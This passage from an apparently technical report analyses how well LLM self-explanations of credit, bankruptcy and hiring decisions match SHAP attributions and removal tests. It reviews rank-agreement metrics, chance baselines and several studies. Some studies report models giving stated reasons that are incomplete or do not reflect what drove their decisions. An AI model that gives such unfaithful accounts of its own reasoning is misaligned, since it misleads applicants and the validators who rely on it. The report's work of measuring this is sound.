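ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. In the order of the table, the differences are −2, 1, −1, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

*Kendall's rank correlation* counts pairs of features:

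τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

C is the number of feature pairs that both explanations rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. Five features make ten pairs. The explanations disagree on three of them: utilisation and the debt ratio, utilisation and income, and the interest rate and income. So τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

Neither correlation gives extra weight to the top of the list. Swapping the first two features lowers Spearman from 1 to 0.9, and so does swapping the last two, although only one of these mistakes would matter to the applicant. *Rank-biased overlap* corrects for this by averaging the top-k overlap over every k, with more weight on small values of k. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the version

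RBO = (1 − p) Σₖ pᵏ⁻¹ × overlapₖ + pⁿ, with p = 1 − 1/n

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n. The example scores 0.68.

*Cosine similarity* uses the scores themselves instead of the ranks:

cos = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine is 0.80 when a is the attributions and b is the stated scores. Multiplying all the scores in one explanation by the same positive number does not change it, so the two explanations can use different units. But one large score can dominate the result. If the attribution for utilisation doubled to −0.36, the cosine would fall to 0.65, even though neither ranking would change.

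Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, prefer Spearman correlation for this kind of work because its scores varied much more across different explanations of the same answer than cosine similarity scores did. The wider spread makes explanations easier to rank, but noise would also widen it, so the finding does not establish that Spearman ranks them correctly.

### What guessing would score

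Most of these numbers overstate how well the two explanations agree. The table compares each number with the average for a random stated order. For cosine similarity, the comparison keeps the correct signs and shuffles the sizes of the stated scores.

| Measure | Example | Average by chance |
|---|---|---|
| First factor matches | 0 | 0.20 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.60 |
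| Rank-biased overlap | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Spearman | 0.50 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.40 | 0 |

The chance level of top-k overlap is k/n, where n is the number of features in the record. An overlap of 0.5 on the top two features is barely above the chance level of 0.40 for five features, but well above the chance level of 0.10 for the 21 features of the LendingClub records. The correlations average zero for random rankings, but they vary widely when there are only five features. Of the 120 possible orders, 27 have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.5 with the attributions. One applicant with five features therefore cannot show whether a model's stated ranking matches the attributions better than chance.

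*Cohen's kappa* builds the correction into the score:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each explanation uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the model had stated that all five features lowered the applicant's score. Four of the five attributions are negative, so it would have matched 80% of them. But a model that always answers "negative" would also match 80%, even if its answers had no connection to how it computed the score. The expected agreement is therefore 80% too, and kappa is 0.

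A model that picks at random from three labels (positive, neutral and negative) agrees a third of the time, and AlMarri and colleagues give this 33% as their baseline. They also recommend reporting kappa. Small samples are a further problem, because with 12 features to label, random picks will match at least seven about 7% of the time.

Overlap scores can be corrected for chance in the same way. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, apply this correction to models that read DNA, where researchers check whether attributions pick out the stretch a protein is known to bind. The chance level varied 3.6-fold between proteins because the stretches differ in length, so equal raw scores did not mean equal success. They also warn against treating 0.5 as a natural midpoint. In the example, the correction reduces the top-2 overlap from 0.50 to 0.17.

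### The disagreement problem

A low score may also arise because attribution methods disagree with one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2024) named this problem and introduced the field's standard measures of it, six formulas based on interviews with 25 data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement.

Four of these apply to the top k features. *Feature agreement* is the share of top-k features that the two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position, *sign agreement* counts only those with the same direction, and *signed rank agreement* requires both. The other two, Spearman's correlation and *pairwise rank agreement*, apply to any set of features the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Krishna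 and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if Spearman's correlation is below 0.50 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. The applicant's two explanations are below the threshold on some measures but not others. Spearman's correlation is exactly 0.50 and sign agreement across all five features is 1, but pairwise rank agreement is 0.70 and rank agreement is only 0.20, because only the loan term has the same rank in both.

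They then compared six attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on two tables of data, a set of news articles and a set of images. For the methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that more would hardly have changed the results, so the disagreements were not mainly noise. One table, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for several defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, a table of loan applicants with more features. It also tended to be about as strong for neural networks as for a simple logistic regression, or stronger.

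The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. Among the top 11 words of a news item, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Kernel SHAP had an average rank correlation of 0.113 with the other methods, against 0.273 for LIME. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP correlated at 0.90 when the features were large regions, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels correlated at 0.001. Agreement evidently depends heavily on what counts as a feature, and there are several ways to define one when an LLM reads a loan record as text.

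*Accurate Ensembles* compared SHAP and LIME in a credit example and found eight features in both top tens, an overlap of 0.80. The two methods' rankings of those eight had a Kendall correlation of 0.43 and a Spearman correlation of 0.52, neither statistically significant. These correlations overstate the agreement because they leave out LIME's top feature, which SHAP ranked eleventh.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

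In the interviews, 84% of the data scientists said they regularly ran into such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 participants, 12 of whom had been interviewed. Each participant saw five pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and chose which one to rely on, or answered that it depended. They picked Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and a method that multiplies each gradient by the input 7.0% of the time.

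About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and didn't refer to the explanation on the screen. In another 32%, participants said one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no clear way of settling them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model.

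Choosing between explanations by intuition favors the more plausible one, and plausibility is the main strength of an LLM's self-explanation. A bank that adopts SHAP as its reference because it is familiar still hasn't established which explanation to trust.

### Reading a self-explanation against the right baseline

A disagreement between a self-explanation and SHAP means little until the reviewer knows how far SHAP disagrees with other attribution methods on the same loans. Suppose that, over a few hundred loans, the model's stated ranking of features has a typical Spearman correlation of 0.40 with SHAP's ranking. If LIME and SHAP correlate at 0.45, the self-explanation is hardly further from SHAP than LIME is, so the 0.40 is weak evidence against the self-explanation. If LIME and SHAP correlate at 0.85, the self-explanation is much further from SHAP than LIME is, and the reviewer needs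 to find out why.

Two attribution methods may agree partly because they share assumptions. Krishna and colleagues found that methods with similar mathematics tended to agree. Methods may disagree because they use different background data or remove features differently, so the reviewer should match these choices as far as possible before treating any remaining difference as uncertainty.

SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision. Hwang and colleagues reran it on the same trained model and the same refused applicant from the German Credit dataset, changing only the random sample of background data. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. The researchers used 100 background records, as the official SHAP tutorials commonly do, and found the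 problem even in high-confidence predictions.

Summarising the background data by k-means clustering made the attributions more consistent between runs, but could move them far from those based on the full data. AlMarri and colleagues summarised their data this way, so consistent results across repeated runs would not have shown that their reference was correct.

A simple safeguard is to first check how much a method's results vary between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) runs each method repeatedly with different random seeds and counts a later change as large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences between those runs. A reviewer can apply the same threshold to the gap between SHAP and a stated ranking.

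### Rounded scores and free text

LLMs tend to give round numbers, which produces ties. In the movie-review experiment by Huang and colleagues, the average sentence had 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 different scores per sentence when it explained first and 5.69 when it answered first. The model's confidence was rounded too, so the occlusion score was exactly zero for 82.6% of words when it explained first and 54.5% when it answered first. When a test required ranking the words, Huang and colleagues broke the ties at random.

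Tied scores can change the result. Suppose the model gives the debt ratio, income and utilisation scores of 0.5 each in absolute value, and the interest rate and loan term 0.1 each. Depending on how the ties are broken, Spearman's correlation with the attributions ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the model's top factor may or may not match the top attribution. Giving tied features their average rank removes this dependence, and the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks is then 0.58. The shortcut formula given above is exact only without ties and would give 0.63. If the model gives every feature the same score, the correlation is undefined, and the analyst should report how many such cases were dropped.

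Free text needs a further step, because someone must decide which features the text names and how it ranks them. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second LLM to extract a rank and a direction for each feature. The rank typically follows the order of mention, which is a doubtful rule for a sentence like "Her income is adequate, but she has used most of her card limit", where the main reason comes last. The phrase "heavy existing debts" could refer to the debt ratio, utilisation or both. Features that the text leaves out have no rank, and treating them as tied for last gives a different result from ignoring them.

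These decisions can change the result by as much as the effects under study. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) used three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 pieces of model reasoning to judge whether each piece acknowledged an influence on the answer. A search for key phrases rated 74.4% as faithful. Adding LLM judges to that search raised the figure to 82.6%, and a separate LLM judge with a stricter standard rated 69.7% as faithful. For one model, two of the classifiers differed by 30.6 percentage points.

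A reviewer can estimate this error by having two people independently code a sample of explanations and calculating kappa between them. Asking the model for a ranked list avoids the coding, but the model might give different reasons in a list than in a sentence, and the sentence may be what the lender has on file.

### Matching the measure to the use

A notice to a refused customer gives only a few reasons, so the order of the remaining features hardly matters. The relevant measure is top-k overlap, where k is the number of reasons in the notice, and it should include only features that counted against the applicant. Income helped her in both explanations, so it would not belong in the notice. Without income, the stated reasons rank the debt ratio first and utilisation second, and the attributions reverse that order. A notice based on the stated reasons would therefore name the right features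 if it gave two reasons, but the wrong one if it gave only one.

A model validator needs to compare whole rankings across many applications. Geng and colleagues argue that governance of credit models requires getting the relative importance of features right, not just listing plausible ones. Kendall's correlation is easier to explain to a committee, since a value of 0.4 means that 70% of feature pairs are in the same order in both rankings, if there are no ties. The validator should also look at the spread, because the average can be acceptable even when some applicants' rankings are nearly reversed. It also matters which features cause the conflicts, because an average correlation won't identify a specific fault such as a model leaving utilisation out of its reasons on every loan.

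## Direct comparisons on loan, bankruptcy and licensing data

In two papers from late 2025, AlMarri and colleagues asked small open LLMs which way each feature affects a prediction, then checked the answers against SHAP values for the same LLMs. The October paper, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, covers two features of a loan record. The December paper, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, covers 47 features from three datasets and is the source of nearly all the numbers here.

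### Two loan features

The October study used LendingClub's records of about 396,000 loans issued between 2007 and 2016. AlMarri and colleagues dropped five columns, including the address and issue date, partly so that the LLMs could not use outside knowledge about places or economic conditions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on about 79,200 loans and computed SHAP values for 250. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

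The paper compares each model's one-word answers about a feature's general effect with SHAP plots for the debt-to-income ratio and the sub-grade. The sub-grade is LendingClub's own risk rating, which runs from A1 (safest) to G5. All three models answered "negative" for the debt-to-income ratio. This matched the SHAP values for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma, high ratios appeared to raise the predicted chance of repayment. For the sub-grade, the answers matched the SHAP values for all three models.

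One of the six comparisons therefore shows a conflict. The paper describes this result in three ways: the self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP in the abstract, "often align" in the results section and "occasionally align" in the conclusion. "Often align" fits the evidence best, though six comparisons are too few to support any general claim. The models also wrote a short explanation with every probability, and the methods section lists a check of those explanations against the SHAP values for the same loan. Someone reviewing a single refusal would need the results of that check, but the paper doesn't report them.

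### Forty-seven features

For the December study, AlMarri and colleagues used three datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Share with that outcome | Features compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish companies | 7,027 | Bankruptcy within a year | 3.9% | 20 |
| LendingClub loans | 79,206 | Full repayment | 80.3% | 12 |
| Hong Kong financial licences | 23,001 | No renewal within a month | 2.1% | 15 |

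The comparison covered only numerical features, so it included 12 of the 21 loan features. The 20 company features were the ones, out of 64 in the original data, that mattered most to a LightGBM model. The LLMs were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

Each model classified each feature twice, once in a single word and once with a written rationale. The table shows how many of these answers matched the feature's SHAP label (positive, neutral or negative). AlMarri and colleagues based the SHAP labels on correlations over 250 records, with cut-offs at ±0.1. The bottom two rows and the "All 47" column are sums of the published counts, calculated for this report.

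| Model | Rationale | Companies (20) | Loans (12) | Licences (15) | All 47 | Mean of the three rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | No | 10 | 8 | 5 | 23 | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | 13 | 8 | 6 | 27 | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 7 | 5 | 9 | 21 | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 25.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 29.4% |
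| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | No | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Yes | 4 | 7 | 5 | 16 | 37.2% |
| **All four** | No | 27 of 80 | 20 of 48 | 22 of 60 | 69 of 188 | 37.4% |
| **All four** | Yes | 29 of 80 | 25 of 48 | 24 of 60 | 78 of 188 | 42.8% |

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that zero-shot LLMs cannot identify a feature's impact on classification. They note that models got the direction of the effect wrong even for their three most important features.

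### What the counts support

Blind guessing among three labels would match about 63 of the 188 judgements. It would match 69 or more about 18% of the time, and 78 or more about 1% of the time. These percentages could be too low, because the four models judged the same features and their results are not independent. Agreement without a rationale is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, and agreement with one is probably a little better than guessing.

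The benefit of asking for a rationale is also uncertain. Agreement rose in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, fell in four and stayed the same in one, although AlMarri and colleagues call the benefit moderate but "consistent". Llama's total remained at 21. Mistral's agreement rose by four features on the loan data but fell by three on the company data. Based on these counts, at least 15 answers improved and at least six got worse. Even if no others changed, a coin toss for each of those 21 answers would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

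Gemma matched 27 of the 47 labels with a rationale. Blind guessing would match that many less than once in a thousand attempts. Qwen matched 14 and Mistral 16, about as many as guessing would. So the paper's conclusion fits Qwen and Mistral much better than it fits Gemma.

Even Gemma's result needs further checking, because the published table gives raw agreement rather than Cohen's kappa. If well over a third of the labels are positive, a model could beat the guessing rate by answering "positive" every time.

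### Which question the models answered

The prompt named the positive class and the feature, and included the question of what impact the feature would have "on the classification task". The scoring treats "positive" as meaning that the feature raises the probability of the positive class. A model could also take the word to mean that the feature is useful for the task or good for the company.

On the loan data, the positive class is full repayment, so something good for the borrower should also raise its probability. On the company data, the positive class is bankruptcy. A model might lower its bankruptcy estimate for profitable companies, as it should, and still answer "positive" for profit because profit is good. That answer would be scored as a failure of self-knowledge. The two examples the paper illustrates have this pattern. Qwen and Mistral answered "positive" for the feature that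 mattered most to their bankruptcy predictions, while its SHAP values fell steeply as the feature rose.

The totals are consistent with this. With a rationale, the models matched 52% of the labels on the loan data, against 38% on the two datasets where the positive class is a bad outcome. The gap does not prove that the wording caused the errors, because loans may be a more familiar subject. Researchers could settle this with little effort by rerunning the test and asking the models whether a higher value of the feature makes bankruptcy more or less likely.

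No version of this prompt would test the reason for a particular decision, because it contains no applicant. AlMarri and colleagues also summarise the SHAP values over many records, so the two sides are comparable, but the result applies only to general statements. It also doesn't cover how much each feature matters. The LLM gave the refused applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and the ratio did lower her score. That answer would pass a test of direction, although her card utilisation lowered the score about twice as much.

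### How firm the SHAP labels are

Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. With 250 records, a feature with no real trend would have a correlation outside the ±0.1 band about 11% of the time. If the true correlation were exactly 0.1, the label would be about equally likely to be positive or neutral. A few extreme values could also determine the sign of a correlation. Among the company features, operating profit divided by financial expenses runs from about −12 to 4,117 even without the most extreme 2% of companies. A single correlation also hides changes of direction, such as the one Gemma seemed to show at high debt ratios in October.

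A separate concern is that the models predicted poorly. AlMarri and colleagues measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. The best result was 0.669, for Gemma on loans. Llama scored 0.524 on bankruptcies, and on licences Llama and Qwen scored 0.439 and 0.433. The paper describes performance as consistently above chance, but these two licence scores are below it.

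A poor predictor can still describe itself accurately. Llama matched nine of the 15 licence labels, more than any other model, on a task where its predictions were worse than chance. The comparison is less reliable when a model's output hardly responds to the record, because the SHAP values are then tiny and their signs may be noise. In the October study, none of the ten features listed for Qwen had an average importance above 0.025, and the debt ratio had 0.006. The estimates also rest on only four random orders per record. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that other background data or more evaluations could change the attributions, and they suggest testing this.

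*TabSHAP* (2026) describes an attribution method that might help with such small effects. It is designed for LLMs fine-tuned on tables. The method removes whole fields, such as "Age: 50", and compares the model's full distribution of output probabilities before and after, which can reveal shifts too small to change a written figure. It measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so it could check a model's stated ranking of fields but not its claims about whether a field raised or lowered the output.

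### The comparison with LightGBM

Both papers also compare the LLMs' SHAP values with LightGBM's, which is a separate question from whether an LLM describes itself correctly. In December, the Kendall correlations between the two rankings of features were mostly close to zero:

| Model | Companies | Loans | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.08 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
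| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.14 |

The direction of effect matched for 55% to 60% of features on average, where chance is about 50%.

The October results suggest that overlapping features are one cause of the disagreement. All three LLMs gave the most weight to LendingClub's grade, which came last of the ten features listed for LightGBM. The sub-grade already contains the grade (B3 implies B), so a trained model needs only one of them, and LightGBM put most of its weight on the sub-grade. Two models can rank such features very differently and still respond to the same risk.

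Redundancy may also explain why a higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered it in all three LLMs. A credit officer would expect the LLMs' result, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM could have captured that risk through the sub-grade, leaving the interest rate with only a residual effect. LightGBM also predicted repayment better than Gemma, with a ROC-AUC of 0.73 against 0.67, so its less intuitive pattern is not necessarily a fault.

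Larger LLMs also do poorly at predicting which features matter most to a fitted credit model. Geng and colleagues had three of them predict the top four features behind the decisions of an XGBoost model, which, like LightGBM, combines many decision trees. The overlap with SHAP was 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.21 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random picks from the 24 features would score 0.17. For a logistic regression on the same loans, Claude and Gemini scored 0.06 and 0.07, well below random. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4-turbo's score to 0.38 on XGBoost and 0.52 on the logistic regression. General knowledge of credit seems to be a poor guide to how a particular model works.

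### Do the answers come from feature names?

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the LLMs relied on the ordinary meaning of words such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities" rather than on the relationships that SHAP captures. As a remedy, they propose replacing the feature names in the prompts with codes such as f1 and f2, then translating the codes back for human readers. They do not report trying this.

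The claim about the stated answers is almost true by design, because the prompt gives the model only a task and a feature name. But the predictions may also depend on the names. A zero-shot LLM has no past loans in its prompt, so it must rely on general knowledge, the feature names and the values in one record. If names influence both the answers and the predictions, they cannot by themselves explain why the two disagree.

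There is good evidence that variable names drive predictions. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five strong LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 datasets from fields such as engineering and biomedicine. The LLMs predicted a number and were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With five examples in the prompt, correct names raised the median R² by 0.343 compared with no names. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns reduced the gain to 0.046. In other tasks, the researchers gave two inputs identical values in every example, so only the names distinguished them. Swapping the names reversed the predicted relationship.

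Replacing names with codes would therefore be a poor test of the hypothesis. A model asked about the impact of "f7" can only guess, so agreement would fall to chance whether or not its original answers were accurate. Swapping two names would be a better test. In the loan data, mortgage accounts and public records (such as bankruptcies) are both small whole numbers, but they suggest opposite things about a borrower. An analyst could swap the two labels in every record, leave the numbers in place and recompute the SHAP values. If the attributions follow the labels, the model's predictions and its general answers both depend on the names. If the attributions stay with the numbers while the answers follow the labels, the answers do not describe the model's behaviour.

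A test of how feature names affect a model has to keep everything else in the prompt the same. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) revisits a well-known experiment in which the prompt without feature names also lacked the surrounding template, so the effects of the two changes could not be separated. Its own version keeps the template, order and formatting, and only replaces the names with identifiers such as feature_001. LendingClub's records are public, so a model may have seen them in training. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) cautions that hiding names cannot by itself rule out such memorisation.

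*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives the clearest sign that an LLM's expectations can override evidence, even when it has been given the right answer. The study had LLMs describe SHAP values for German Credit, the table of loan applicants used in earlier examples. Three values sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. They accounted for 43% of the errors about direction. GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also ranked checking-account status first regardless of its SHAP rank. These LLMs were describing another model's decisions, but the same tendency would distort their explanations of their own decisions. The results for the two stronger models suggest that this tendency weakens as models improve.

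### Errors and contradictions in written explanations

In *Exploring the Reliability of Self-explanation and its Relationship with Classification*, Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025) of American Express had Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5-3.8B and Gemma-2-2B classify applicants from the German Credit dataset and explain each decision. They then annotated 100 cases per model, looking for statements that contradicted the applicant's record and for faulty logic, such as citing a bad attribute as a reason for a good classification.

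Factual errors appeared in 18% of Llama's explanations and 24% of both Phi's and Gemma's. Faulty logic was far more common, appearing in 81% of explanations from Llama, 60% from Phi and 52% from Gemma. A reviewer who only checked explanations against the file would therefore have picked Llama, the model with the most faulty logic.

Neither check measures faithfulness. If a model misreads an applicant's savings and refuses her for that reason, an explanation that repeats the mistake is faithful but factually wrong. A tidy explanation with accurate facts may also be unrelated to how the model made its decision.

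Yuan and colleagues also report a statistically significant relationship between flawed explanations and wrong classifications, and suggest using explanation quality as a proxy for confidence. Their statistics do not support this. The published p-values fit a test of whether four groups (right or wrong, flawed or not) are equal in size, which does not test whether flawed explanations and wrong classifications are related. For Gemma's 50 negative cases, the reported statistic of 96.24 is exactly what that test gives if the model misclassified all 50 and made a factual error in eight of the explanations. Gemma's accuracy of 0.51 on a balanced dataset is consistent with this. If every classification was wrong, these cases cannot show whether explanation errors are more common when the classification is wrong, even though the reported p-value is 10⁻²⁰.

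A later paper, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), gives another reason for caution about the proposed proxy. On 150 medical licensing questions, it found that correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones.

### Newer models and single decisions

No published study appears to have repeated AlMarri and colleagues' SHAP comparison using stronger models. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) compares LLM rationales with SHAP values, but it uses teaching transcripts, and the SHAP values come from a different language model. Several other 2026 studies use structured records but measure influence without SHAP. Some also ask the model about single decisions, which AlMarri and colleagues did not do.

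In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four LLMs choose between two options, such as two drugs or two public policies. They tested each model with and without extended reasoning. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and the model named the attribute that mattered most to its choice. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices on 400 other problems and used it to infer which attribute had driven each new choice. The regression predicted the choice 80% of the time, and the named attribute matched the inferred one 61% of the time.

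The 61% match rate probably understates the models' self-knowledge. In 20% of cases, the regression predicted the wrong option and inferred an attribute that favours it, so a model that names an attribute favouring its own choice cannot match. If models always named such an attribute, the match rate in the other 80% of cases would be about 76%. The models also almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a label's border, when the researchers included one. Extended reasoning helped some models and hurt others. On the policy problems, it raised agreement from 55% to 75% for GPT-5-nano and lowered it from 66% to 46% for Ministral-3-14B.

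Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured influence in a similar way for hiring. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, they built 10,800 freelancer profiles from every combination of a set of attributes and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score each against 16 project descriptions. A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. When a model's scores are this regular, a general question about an attribute's influence has a definite answer, and a reviewer could check the model's response against it without SHAP or background data.

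Inaccurate explanations may also cluster around certain features. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared features within seven datasets by their relative rate of highly misleading explanations, where 1.0 is neutral. The rate was 1.83 for radiation therapy in breast-cancer records and 1.60 for education in income records, but about 1.0 for race, sex and age. An audit that tested only protected characteristics would have missed the features with the highest rates.

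*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), from the bank BNY, is the study closest to a lender's situation. It tested eight model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 invented client records with 18 fields each. Each configuration matched every client with one of 13 financial advisers and listed the three fields it said had most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed one field at a time to a very different value, ran each altered record three times and counted how often the recommendation changed.

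The order of the three named fields had an average Spearman correlation of 0.35 with these scores. In 57.6% of responses, at least one unnamed field scored higher than the lowest-scoring named field. The model's choices were still far better than chance, since three random picks from 18 fields would be the top three only once in 816 attempts. Scores based on three runs are also coarse, and the highest of 15 unnamed fields will sometimes be high by luck.

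Across all clients, Pawar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how often the models named a field and how much changing that field affected recommendations on average. The models' reasons therefore reflected which fields generally mattered, but the three fields named for a given client were much less reliable. A validator who checked only the overall pattern would have approved explanations that were often incomplete for the individual client.

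## Removing the named features to see whether the decision changes

A *removal test* checks each ranking separately against the model's behaviour, so it can help show which is closer to the truth, while a correlation between the rankings only measures how well they agree. The analyst deletes or alters the features named in an explanation, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If a feature mattered as much as the explanation implies, removing it should make a large difference. The test works for rankings from SHAP, rankings from the model's own answer and random rankings.

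### A removal test on the refused applicant

The three-feature model from the worked Shapley example gave the applicant a 0.40 probability of repayment, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.50. The Shapley values put utilisation first among the features that counted against her, then the debt-to-income ratio. Income comes last because it helped her. Suppose the model's stated ranking reverses the first two. Removing the features in each order gives these scores:

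| Features removed | Shapley order | Stated order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The first | 0.70 (utilisation) | 0.55 (debt ratio) |
| The first two | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.70 |

*Comprehensiveness* is the average loss of support for the model's decision over these steps. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define it as

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [ f(x) − f(x without its top l features) ]

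where L is the number of features, l runs from 0 to L, and f is the probability of the outcome the model predicted. Here that outcome is failure to repay, so f(x) is 0.60 and falls as the repayment score rises. The Shapley order gets (0 + 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.30)/4 = 0.24 and the stated order gets 0.20. Higher is better.

*Sufficiency* works in the other direction. The analyst starts from an empty record, adds the features from the top of the ranking, and averages how far the prediction still is from the original:

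sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [ f(x) − f(only the top l features) ]

A lower score is better because a good ranking restores the prediction quickly. The Shapley order scores 0.10 and the stated order 0.125. The gaps on both measures are small because the two orders differ at only one step.

*Decision flip* tests record only whether the decision changes, not how much the score changes. One version removes the top feature. Another measures the fraction of features that the analyst must remove before the decision changes. The two explanations tie on these tests because the applicant scores 0.70 without her utilisation and 0.55 without her debt ratio, and the lender would approve her at either score. The reason given to the loan officer therefore passes a test of whether it was decisive, although it was not the most important factor.

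To test explanations of many decisions at once, an analyst can remove the top 10% of features from every record, then the top 20% and so on, and plot the model's accuracy at each stage. The *area under the removal curve* is small if accuracy drops sharply early on, so a smaller area indicates a better explanation.

The usual measure of counterfactual explanations is *validity*, the share of proposed edits that change the decision when the analyst runs the model on the edited record. Validity alone is easy to achieve. If the model proposes raising the applicant's income from $58,000 to $500,000, the decision will probably change, but she learns little about why the lender refused her. A useful counterfactual must also be close to the smallest edit that changes the decision. Mayne and colleagues tested both properties on tabular data with two possible outcomes. The models' counterfactuals were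 usually valid but changed far more than necessary, and when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the edits often failed to change the decision.

Removal tests can also fail a correct explanation if two features carry the same information. Zhou and Shah give the example of a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one of the adjectives leaves the verdict unchanged. Similarly, a model might rely heavily on LendingClub's sub-grade and still return nearly the same score without it, because the grade remains in the record. Comprehensiveness reduces this problem by removing more features.

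### ChatGPT and 100 film reviews

In 2023, Huang and colleagues applied these tests to ChatGPT's word scores for 100 sentences from film reviews. They compared the scores with occlusion and LIME. These are the results when ChatGPT gave its answer before its explanation:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Decisions flipped by removing the top word | Share of words removed before a flip |
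|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% |
| Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% |

No method performed best overall, yet every pair of methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences per explanation, which took about 20 minutes, while the model gave its self-explanation with its answer. Huang and colleagues therefore suggested self-explanations as a faster substitute for LIME.

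A tie between contradictory explanations may mean only that the test is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. ChatGPT used few distinct values for its word scores and its confidence, and removing words often changed nothing. In one example, its confidence that a review was positive fell only from 0.90 to 0.80 as the researchers cut the sentence down to "One of the , movies". They also did not test removing words in a random order. Zhou and Shah tested random orders on RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained to classify film reviews, and found a comprehensiveness of 0.218, against 0.682 for LIME. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but ChatGPT's 0.27 would be a poor score on RoBERTa.

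In the same study, ChatGPT classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave no explanation, 88% when it explained afterwards and 85% when it explained first. Huang and colleagues therefore treated each prompt as a different model, and computed occlusion and LIME with the same prompt that had produced the self-explanation. A lender should likewise run removal tests with the exact prompt it uses for real applications, including any request for reasons.

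### Human judgement as a rival explanation

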